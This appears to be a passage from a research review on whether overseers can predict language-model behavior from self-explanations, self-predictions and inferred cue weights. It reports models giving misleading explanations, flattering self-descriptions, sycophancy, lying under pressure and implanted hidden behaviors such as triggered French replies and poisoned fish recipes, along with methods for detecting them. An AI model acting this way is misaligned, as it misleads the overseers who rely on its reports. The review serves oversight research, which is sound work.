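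Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline without the example, using the six Qwen 3 models as targets. The example and the explanation together improved predictions most for Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations had helped least when the baseline included the example. This model gives nearly the same answer to every case in a dataset, which a predictor would not expect from knowing the task. One example reveals much of this pattern, and an explanation of why a particular patient is ill, for instance, adds little.

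How much an explanation seems to help therefore depends on what the predictor has already seen. An overseer who has watched a model for months already predicts its behavior much better than one who has seen a single answer, and might gain less from the same explanation.

### Explanations from other models work almost as well

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the gains came from information about the target by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family. Depending on the family, the normalized gain was between 30.2% and 35.9% with the targets' own explanations and between 28.0% and 33.2% with the substitutes.

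A model's own explanations improved predictions more than the substitutes did in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, which studies of models predicting themselves test more directly. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it did not depend on the target writing the explanation.

Some of the shared gain probably came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict a change too often. When the target gave the same answer to both cases, the predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to 12% to 20%. A predictor that sees two patients who differ only in age may predict different answers because the question seems to draw attention to age. Any sensible explanation that stresses symptoms instead will make this error less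 likely.

The substitute explanations may also have described the target models correctly. If two models weigh a patient's symptoms in much the same way, a predictor can learn about one from the other's explanation. A gain that remains after the substitution is therefore not specific to one model, but it need not come from knowledge of the correct answers either, because the models could share a mistaken belief about which symptoms matter.

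In one example from the employee dataset, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models gave different answers about a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's explanation, which described the cues it relied on, but were wrong when they had the other model's explanation.

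Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar check on reading comprehension in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

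One of their cases suggests why. A passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine, and the test question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the target's reasoning about the first question, GPT-5-mini predicted that the target would name a year. That reasoning included the fact that the passage does not mention an Eastern office. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the target would give no answer. This prediction would have been right for any model that had read the passage carefully.

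This may also explain why the two studies disagree on whether reasoning or short explanations help more. In Hong and Roth's study, step-by-step reasoning improved predictions by 18 to 24 points, while short explanations written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the Qwen 3 models' short explanations were more useful than their reasoning. Reasoning about a passage can contain facts that answer another question about it, but reasoning about one patient is less likely to settle the diagnosis of another. The reasoning in Mayne and colleagues' study was also about five times as long as the explanations.

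### Stronger predictors gain less

The two strongest predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their higher baselines account for only part of the difference, because their normalized gains were also lower, at about 24% compared with 33% to 36%.

The three weaker predictors reached accuracies of 77% to 80% with explanations, while the two stronger ones reached 78% and 79% without them. This comparison is rough, because the stronger predictors judged only about a sixth as many pairs. Still, it suggests that a better predictor could work out from the case and one example much of what the weaker predictors learned from the explanations. Current models are stronger than any of these five, so explanations may help them even less.

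Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations can harm a strong predictor. They studied unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations, where the cause is less obvious than in a table of symptoms. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's two parameters apparently caused the error, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

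Karvonen and colleagues trained target models to write explanations of such behavior, then asked other models to predict which edits to a prompt would change it. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. They contained confident, specific statements about what would happen after an edit, and many of these statements were wrong. Believing them did little harm to weak predictors, but it led strong predictors to abandon better guesses of their own.

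### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five predictors were wrong in roughly 5% to 15% of cases even though they had the explanation. If five predictors were each 80% accurate and made their errors independently, all five would be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. Asking several models to read the same explanation therefore protects against error much less than it would if their errors were independent.

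The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. But the count includes every case that all five predictors got wrong when shown the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it, so it overstates how often explanations cause the error.

One of these cases is a version of the trolley problem in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women. A model that followed the stated principle would continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

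GPT-5.2 spared the women in both cases. Its first answer was consistent with both a rule of sparing women and the principle of inaction, and only the second case could distinguish the two. A predictor that hadn't seen the explanation might have considered both rules, but one that trusted it would have ruled out sparing women, the rule that correctly predicted the second answer. However, the targets answered each question only once, so these two answers can't establish that GPT-5.2 has a stable preference for sparing women.

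Despite such cases, the broader results don't support the idea that models hide their use of sensitive attributes. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common than usual when the two people differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common when education or occupation differed. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information.

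### The pea and the dollar bill

Mayne and colleagues kept the two cases in each pair similar because a test case very different from the first measures what the predictor knows about the world. Their example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which introduced a test of whether people can use a language model's explanation to infer its answers to related questions.

In the example, a model answers that a bee hummingbird cannot balance a scale with a pea on the other side, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The test question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The explanation shows that the model compares weights and takes a pea to weigh about 1 gram, but not what weight it would use for a dollar bill. A predictor who knows that a bill weighs about 1 gram will expect the model to answer yes, and will be right if the model uses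 the same weight.

A correct prediction here depends partly on the predictor and the model using the same fact. If the model uses 3 grams as the weight of a bill, it will answer no, and the prediction will be wrong even though the model applied exactly the reasoning it had described.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* acknowledges this problem. Finding out what the model believes in every case would take too long, so participants had to follow the model's explanation wherever it applied and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. The study excluded questions where participants said the explanation did not allow a prediction. On the remaining yes-or-no questions, predictions based on GPT-4's explanations matched its answers 81% to 84% of the time.

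That figure has no baseline, so it does not show how many of the predictions would have been right without an explanation. The explanations clearly influenced people, since accuracy fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify the answer the models had not chosen. But this shows only that bad explanations can mislead people, and good ones might still add little to what people would have guessed.

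Subtracting a baseline partly solves the problem in the dollar bill example, because the predictor knows the bill's weight with or without the explanation. But a predictor who learns from the explanation that the model compares weights can use this only if they know what a bill weighs. The gain therefore still depends on the predictor's general knowledge as well as on the explanation.

Very similar cases have a different drawback, because a predictor can repeat the first answer for the second case, which leaves little for an explanation to improve. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as they raised the maximum number of features that could differ from one to three to five. They chose a limit of two as a compromise.

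### People become more confident but hardly more accurate

Most of this evidence comes from language models acting as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. Hong and Roth instructed them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own opinion. In a second phase, the participants also saw GPT-4's explanation.

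Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. This normalized gain of about 5% may be due to chance, since the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Every participant saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of that increase may come from considering the question a second time.

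An overseer in this position would be much more confident in their predictions, even though the predictions would be hardly more accurate. This matters because people who feel sure of what a model will do are less likely to check.

The participants' comments show how explanations helped and misled them. Some found a fact in the explanation that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a national program of free and cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict whether GPT-4 would say that students are guaranteed lunch. Others changed a correct prediction because of a detail that sounded relevant. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

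Language models gained much more in the same kind of test. The weaker of two predictors improved by about 30 points and the stronger by about 15. Part of the gain may have come from the predictors answering more often, since they could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation. This is below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that refusals counted as errors.

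A language model made the same prediction as the participants on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. With two possible answers, this is not far above chance. If an explanation improves a language model's predictions, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will help a human overseer.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

Outside experiments, people often judge a model from a few answers without studying its explanations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

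For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn. They were more likely to change an estimate after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one, and they treated success on one question as evidence about similar questions.

These patterns do not always hold for language models. Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic, and it tracked players swapping positions in one soccer puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. People who saw it succeed became more confident that it would solve the problems it got wrong.

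A more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may give it all three kinds of question. If there are equally many of each, it will answer 67% correctly. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, will correctly answer every question it receives.

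To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored each one by how well people's expectations matched its performance. If b is the expected probability of a correct answer, a question scores b when the model is right and α·(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α penalizes misplaced trust more. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model when b is above 50%, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99%. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the scores between 0 and 1.

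Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold (0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored best at 99% (0.392). The score at 99% depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, the expected probability of a correct answer averaged a little over 0.6 for both models, so GPT-4's disadvantage was small. It arose because seeing more correct answers raises expectations for all questions, including those the model will get wrong.

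The expectations in this calculation came from the small language model that had learned people's patterns, and the participants did not know which model they were judging. All eight models are long out of date. The study is better evidence about how people generalize than about which models to trust today, and people's expectations may have changed as they gained experience with language models.

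Researchers, like other users, can wrongly expect a model to generalize as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models in place of human participants, warns that human-like answers can encourage this expectation. A model may give human-like answers in a well-known experiment because its training data included that experiment, in which case the answers give little reason to expect human-like behavior in a new one.

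## Language models predicting themselves

An overseer can also ask a language model what it would do. If the answer is right, the model may have information about itself that other predictors lack. But it may also have described how AI models usually behave, or solved the task and assumed it would answer correctly. Researchers try to separate these explanations by having other models predict the first model's behavior.

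### Models trained to predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to answer questions about what they would say. For example, a model had to name the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The question was about a property of the continuation because a model asked for the continuation itself could ignore the question and complete the phrase. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

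Each model learned from 30,000 examples of its own behavior. A second model learned from the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, and both were tested on new datasets. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model did better on its own answers, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

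Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behavior.

Models did not have this advantage on every kind of prediction. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when a user questioned it with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each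 model predicted its own behavior only as well as the other model predicted it.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why it succeeds when the answer is a single word and fails when it is a whole story. This method is also a form of projection, but the predictor and the target are the same model, so the prediction can be right even if the model has no description of its own habits.

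In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such a process would use information inside the model, but argue that it does not require the model to represent its own states. They also show that knowledge of the task can be mistaken for self-knowledge. In earlier experiments, models saw example texts with labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity, then predicted the labels of new texts. Simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the texts' meaning, the models did little better than guessing the most common label.

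More direct evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as they ran. At the best settings, the models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported such an intervention when only the prompt's wording had pushed them toward a concept. Those models may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

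### Similar models predict each other better

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object to Binder and colleagues' result, which came from comparing quite different models. They argue that if models are better at predicting models more similar to them, each model will predict itself best simply because nothing is more similar to it.

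Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without training any of them to predict themselves. They measured a model's actual preference between two sentences by how much more probable the model made one than the other. They took its stated preference from its answer to a question such as which sentence is better English. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own actual preferences and with those of every other model.

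They measured similarity in two ways. The first ranked pairs by how closely the models were related. A model paired with itself ranked highest, followed by copies trained from different random starting points, the original and instruction-trained versions of one model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. The second measure was the correlation between two models' actual preferences, which doesn't depend on how either model answers questions.

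Answering the objection would require a model's stated preferences to fit its own actual preferences better than similarity alone predicts. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed. A model's stated preferences generally fit the actual preferences of similar models better than those of less similar ones, but they fit its own slightly less well than similarity would predict. The same pattern appeared when models chose the next word in encyclopedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences.

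However, this test is hard to pass, because a model can fail it even when it does read its own preferences. Suppose a model reads its preferences imperfectly, so that its stated preferences correlate at 0.20 with its actual ones, and a second model's actual preferences correlate at 0.80 with the first's. If the errors are unrelated to the second model, the first model's stated preferences will correlate at 0.16 (0.20 × 0.80) with the second's actual ones. The correlation is exactly proportional to the similarity between the models, so the first model shows no extra advantage in predicting itself.

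If the model relies instead on knowledge of grammar that both models share, its stated preferences may fit both models equally well, with a correlation of 0.20. They then fit the model itself less well than similarity predicts, which is closer to what Song and colleagues found. But the difference between 0.16 and 0.20 is small, and no correlation in the grammar experiment exceeded 0.25, even when a model was compared with itself.

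Their result also cannot show that models trained to predict themselves lack an advantage. Testing this would require repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with near copies of the target, such as versions from different random starting points, and training the copies on the same record of the target's behavior. If the target still predicted itself clearly better than the copies predicted it, general similarity would probably not explain the difference.

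### Words, dilemmas and clues

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, also tested self-prediction without special training. Their benchmark, published in March 2026, has 796 items divided among four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, up to the tenth, of the response the model would give
- predicting which of two actions the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step
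- identifying which of five similarly worded questions had produced one of the model's responses
- guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the model

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models give different answers, so that no model could succeed by recalling a standard answer. On such tasks, however, a model that uses its own answer as its prediction will often be right about itself and wrong about others. The other models also had no record of the target's behavior to learn from, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' experiment. The comparison therefore supports an advantage for self-prediction, but doesn't show whether it comes from self-knowledge or from the predictor's similarity to the target.

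For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 both to choose without reasoning and to predict, also without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer than the immediate choices to what it chose after reasoning. The researchers interpret this as the model having access to its longer-term behavior.

More cautious predictions could produce the same result. The study used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a low probability for something that happens often. If the model chooses one action 70% of the time, a prediction of 99% scores 0.78, while a prediction of 50% scores 0.08, which is far better because lower is better, even though it doesn't identify the favored action. Comparing the model's predictions with equally cautious ones from another model would show whether caution contributes to the result.

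### Descriptions that fit other models equally well

These studies mostly concern a single response, but an overseer may need to know a model's tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe such tendencies. They used nine evaluations and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

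In the sycophancy evaluation, a user insisted on a different option after a model had answered an exam question correctly. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up its answer in each exam subject, then correlated these rates with the model's predictions. Other evaluations covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and forbidden actions by an airline booking agent.

They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the predictions with those of other models. The table shows average correlations between the predictions and the target's measured behavior.

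| Information available | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Target's measured behavior in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 for the average of other models' answers about themselves |

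More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The best predictor of the target model's behavior was the average measured behavior of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53, and it requires no questions to the target. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. This resembles what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, or knowing the typical answer to each question.

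That conclusion requires behavior on which models actually differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that sampling error would allow a perfect predictor. If r is 0.60 and c is 0.90, the share is 0.56. It was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard. A failure to find self-knowledge there means little.

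The share was about 0.97 for the airline agent's forbidden actions, but each model had only seven test cases in that evaluation and based its predictions on the start of a long conversation. Demographic bias is a better test, with 33 cases per model and a share of 0.76. When given the exact questions there, models scored 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

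### Testing the claim that self-descriptions are generic

An average of several models' answers has an advantage over one model's answer because averaging cancels some of the errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behavior and against that of each other model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with the other models' behavior, so the answers fitted other models almost as well as the one that gave them.

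Models might also answer about themselves when asked about AI agents in general. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" from the description as well as from the question. In their development data, the two versions scored 0.37 and 0.38.

However, rewording can't stop a model from working through a test question. When models predicted a named model's exam results, their predictions correlated at 0.28 with their own results but only at 0.21 with the named model's. Answers about other AI systems can therefore contain information about the model giving them, so equal scores for the two kinds of question do not prove that the answers are generic. The comparison of 0.27 with 0.25 is stronger evidence.

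Language models may still have a little self-knowledge. Even after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behavior, predictions based on the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with the target's behavior. Some of this correlation may reflect a better reading of the questions, which would also help in predicting other models.

An earlier sign of self-knowledge was not replicated in the final test. In the development data, models' answers fitted their own behavior clearly better than they fitted other models' behavior on two evaluations, by 0.21 for misuse under pressure and 0.17 for exam accuracy. In the final test, these advantages fell to −0.11 and 0.03. Before that test, Blandfort and Pawar had specified what they expected for thirteen outcomes. Nine outcomes matched their expectations, one matched partly and three did not.

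The frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described themselves no better than the smaller ones. The estimated difference was 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement is still possible.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models with only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results.

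They also trained four models the way Binder and colleagues had. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its tendencies hardly improved, with correlations of 0.18 before training and 0.19 afterward. Perhaps the internal activity behind a single response contains information about that response, but not about how often the model acts a certain way across many situations. If so, a model's advantage in predicting its next word need not extend to predicting its habits.

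### Reports of hidden behaviors

Fine-tuning can give a model habits that appear only under rare conditions, and the model does not normally mention them when asked about itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, July 2026) describes a way to make a model report such habits. The study used seven versions of Qwen3-14B with implanted behaviors and one without. One version replied in French when a prompt contained a rare marker, and another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes but not to other recipes.

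The researchers compared the model's internal activity on up to 500 of its fine-tuning examples with its activity on ordinary prompts, and used the average difference to represent the behavior. They then trained a small add-on (an adapter) to keep this pattern active while the model answered general questions, such as whether anything about its responses was unusual. Another part of the training kept the model describing the behavior in English, since it might otherwise start replying in French.

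This method detected all seven behaviors. An earlier one, Introspection Adapters, trains a single adapter on many models with known behaviors and then applies it to new models. Between 0% and 100% of its reports were correct, depending on the behavior and how the model had learned it. When none were correct, more than 95% of its responses described the wrong behavior. The new method produced about half as many false reports.

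An auditor needs the fine-tuning data to use the new method, and could often discover the behavior by reading that data, for example by noticing that 30% of the examples have replies in French. Self-reports are more useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that these reports also revealed general misbehavior that was not obvious from the data.

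When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the behavior's activity pattern with a random one, the model did not report the behavior. The reports therefore depended on information inside the model, but the researchers had to find that information and train the model to express it. Success with the adapter does not suggest that an ordinary model would answer reliably if simply asked.

### What an overseer gains from asking

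*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models were no better at judging their own temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of their output) than at judging the temperature of other models.

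An overseer can run the model to see a short response. Asking it what it would do is more attractive when the situation is expensive or dangerous to recreate, but a model's description of its own tendencies is a poor guide in those cases. Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behavior of a similar model, or asking how AI agents in general would act. With the exact test questions, asking about AI agents in general was about as accurate as asking about the model itself, and less biased. It underestimated rates by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the question about the model.

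A model's assurance that it would not do something is weak evidence that it won't. In the evaluation of misuse under pressure, models given only a description of the situation denied that they would ever misbehave, but many of them did. Prompts that produced more admissions generally made the predictions less accurate.

Asking the model can still be worthwhile when the overseer wants an explanation of a particular answer, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those from other models. After a model is fine-tuned, the overseer can also use a report obtained with an adapter to decide what to test. If the report describes poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, for instance, the overseer can ask the model for several fish recipes and check them.

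## Measuring which cues a language model uses

An overseer can also infer a model's policy from its answers, as Hammond did with Todd's clinicians, without asking the model to describe itself. Language models suit this method because they can judge thousands of cases and researchers can compare the inferred policy with what goes on inside the model.

### Recovering the weights

Suppose a model picks one apartment from each of several hundred pairs. A researcher has invented the apartments, drawing the size, quietness and price of each at random and independently of one another. This is called a conjoint experiment, and it is common in research on people's preferences. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that randomizing all the features jointly lets researchers estimate their causal effects. If the model tends to choose larger apartments, this can't be because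 they are also quieter, since size and quietness are unrelated in these pairs.

The researcher then estimates the weights, usually with logistic regression. It assumes that the model chooses apartment A over apartment B with probability

P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the sizes of the two apartments, a₂ and b₂ their quietness, and so on. The regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If size has a weight of 2 and quietness a weight of 1, an apartment that is one standard deviation larger but one standard deviation noisier has s = 1, so the model should choose it 73% of the time.

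All the weights grow if the model makes the same trade-offs more consistently, so researchers look at the ratios between weights. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the feature's value in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used this method and found that language models valued each additional floor at well below the human value of about HK$22.

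Finally, the researcher checks the weights on choices that played no part in estimating them, as Hammond did with the clinicians.

Studies of people rarely have enough cases to estimate the weight of each cue, whereas with a language model the main limit on the number of cases is cost. Dhami and Mumpower describe a survey in which Dhami and Ayton asked 81 British judges for bail decisions in 41 invented cases with nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were repeats to check each judge's consistency, and another seven were used to test the fitted policies. That left 27 cases to estimate nine weights, or three cases per cue, while Dawes's rule of thumb calls for 15 or 20 per cue.

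A simpler method is to change one cue and hold everything else fixed, as *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) does. This directly measures how much the cue matters in that case, without assuming a weighted sum, but the cue may matter more or less in other cases.

### Invented cases and natural ones

Drawing cues independently produces some implausible cases, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 25 years of credit history. A model may treat such applications as errors or tests, and weights estimated from them may not hold for real applicants.

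Brunswik argued that researchers should instead sample cases from the situations they want to draw conclusions about, an approach he called representative design. Following this principle, Hammond and colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 real highways from ten cues, such as lane width, and compared the judgments with accident rates. Natural cases show how well a fitted policy predicts the judge in practice, and they are the right basis for calculating G. But researchers can't use them to cleanly separate the effects of cues that nearly always occur together.

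Few studies of judgment policies have used representative cases. Hammond admitted that he had not always used them, because he feared becoming "isolated and ostracized".

An overseer can combine the two approaches by estimating weights from invented cases and testing them on natural ones. If the weights predict new invented cases well but natural cases badly, the model may be reacting to something the invented cases lack, or it may treat invented cases differently.

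### The weights of a court and a lender

Weller and Barkett used natural cases to compare the weights that language models give to cues with those of two organizations. Besides the German credit data, they took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. Each case had 45 yes-or-no cues, on matters such as delay and legal counsel. Ten models decided each case from a profile of these cues. They then fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's.

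GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast matched the court best, at 0.84, followed by GPT-5.4 (0.82), Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.75), Gemma 4 (0.71) and Minimax M2.7 (0.59). Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all within 0.09 of zero, and GPT-5.4-nano was at −0.21. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano to about 0.7 and Haiku to about 0.6. Showing a model how its own weights differed from the court's was riskier, because it lowered Grok's match from 0.84 to 0.50.

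Models that matched the court's weights more closely reached the court's decision more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts. The lens model equation predicts this relationship if the models are about equally consistent.

The credit results were different:

| Model | Match with the lender | Accuracy | Applicants rated good risks | Predictability from the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
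| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 68.0% | 0.93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 37.5% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 0.94 |

The last column gives the probability that, among applicants left out of the fitting, the fitted policy scores one the model approved above one it rejected. For the lender's own decisions, this probability was only 0.78. The models therefore follow the cues more consistently than the lender does, but with different weights, so erratic decisions don't explain their poor accuracy.

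Weller and Barkett also measured how much weight the lender and the models gave to attributes that discrimination law protects. Personal status and sex received a 0.16 share of the weight in the lender's policy and 0.08 in the average model's, and foreign-worker status received 0.13 and 0.11. When the prompt described the lender's policy, the models gave more weight to the applicant's checking account (from 0.18 to 0.35) and the length of the loan (from 0.06 to 0.18). But four of the five gave less weight to foreign-worker status, although the lender used it. An overseer who assumed that the models would adopt the lender's whole policy would have been wrong about foreign-worker status.

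### Similar results from different weights

The five models' accuracies are within ten percentage points of each other, but their decisions differ. Given their approval rates, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek must have disagreed about at least 62.5% of the applicants. Half of the applicants were good risks, so a model could reach 50% accuracy by rejecting everyone. DeepSeek came close to this, approving only about 33 people, so the estimates of its weights are also less certain than those for the other models.

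Two judges can also agree on most decisions but have different weights, like the two people who estimated house prices, one from floor area and the other from the number of rooms. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0 because they share no cue. But if the two cues correlate at 0.90, the judges will agree on whether a house is worth more than average about 86% of the time. Cosine similarity therefore understates how well one would predict the other on ordinary houses. On invented houses with independent cues, they would agree only half the time.

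### A second lens inside the model

Researchers can see the cues a human judge receives and the answer the judge gives, but not what happens in between, some of which they can measure in an open language model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore divides the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses. The first is how the language model encodes a text's cues in its internal activity, and the second is how it reads an answer out of that activity.

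Laubrock asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. To find out what the models encoded, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the author from a model's internal activity, and tested them on other texts.

A sensitivity score, d′, measures how well the probes and the answers each distinguish human text from AI text. A score of 0 means no ability to tell them apart, and a negative score means ranking them the wrong way around. At a d′ of 1, a judge correctly ranks about 76% of pairs containing one human and one AI text.

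The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers mostly had a d′ near zero or below. Post-training lowered their d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), though not for every model and type of text. Commercial models did no better in pilot work. GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of the chat messages it had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized at most 14% of its own.

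A lens model analysis of the chat messages, using 34 text properties as cues, suggests why the answers were so poor. For four post-trained models, the G between their answers and the true authorship was between −0.49 and −0.61. Most of these models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, but in this collection the human messages contained more of both. The probes had a G of 0.69 to 0.78, but Laubrock had trained them on the correct answers, so this only confirms that the cues were available inside the models. Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did.

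Someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of this. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so it would simply have seemed biased toward that answer. The reversed ranking appeared only in the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers.

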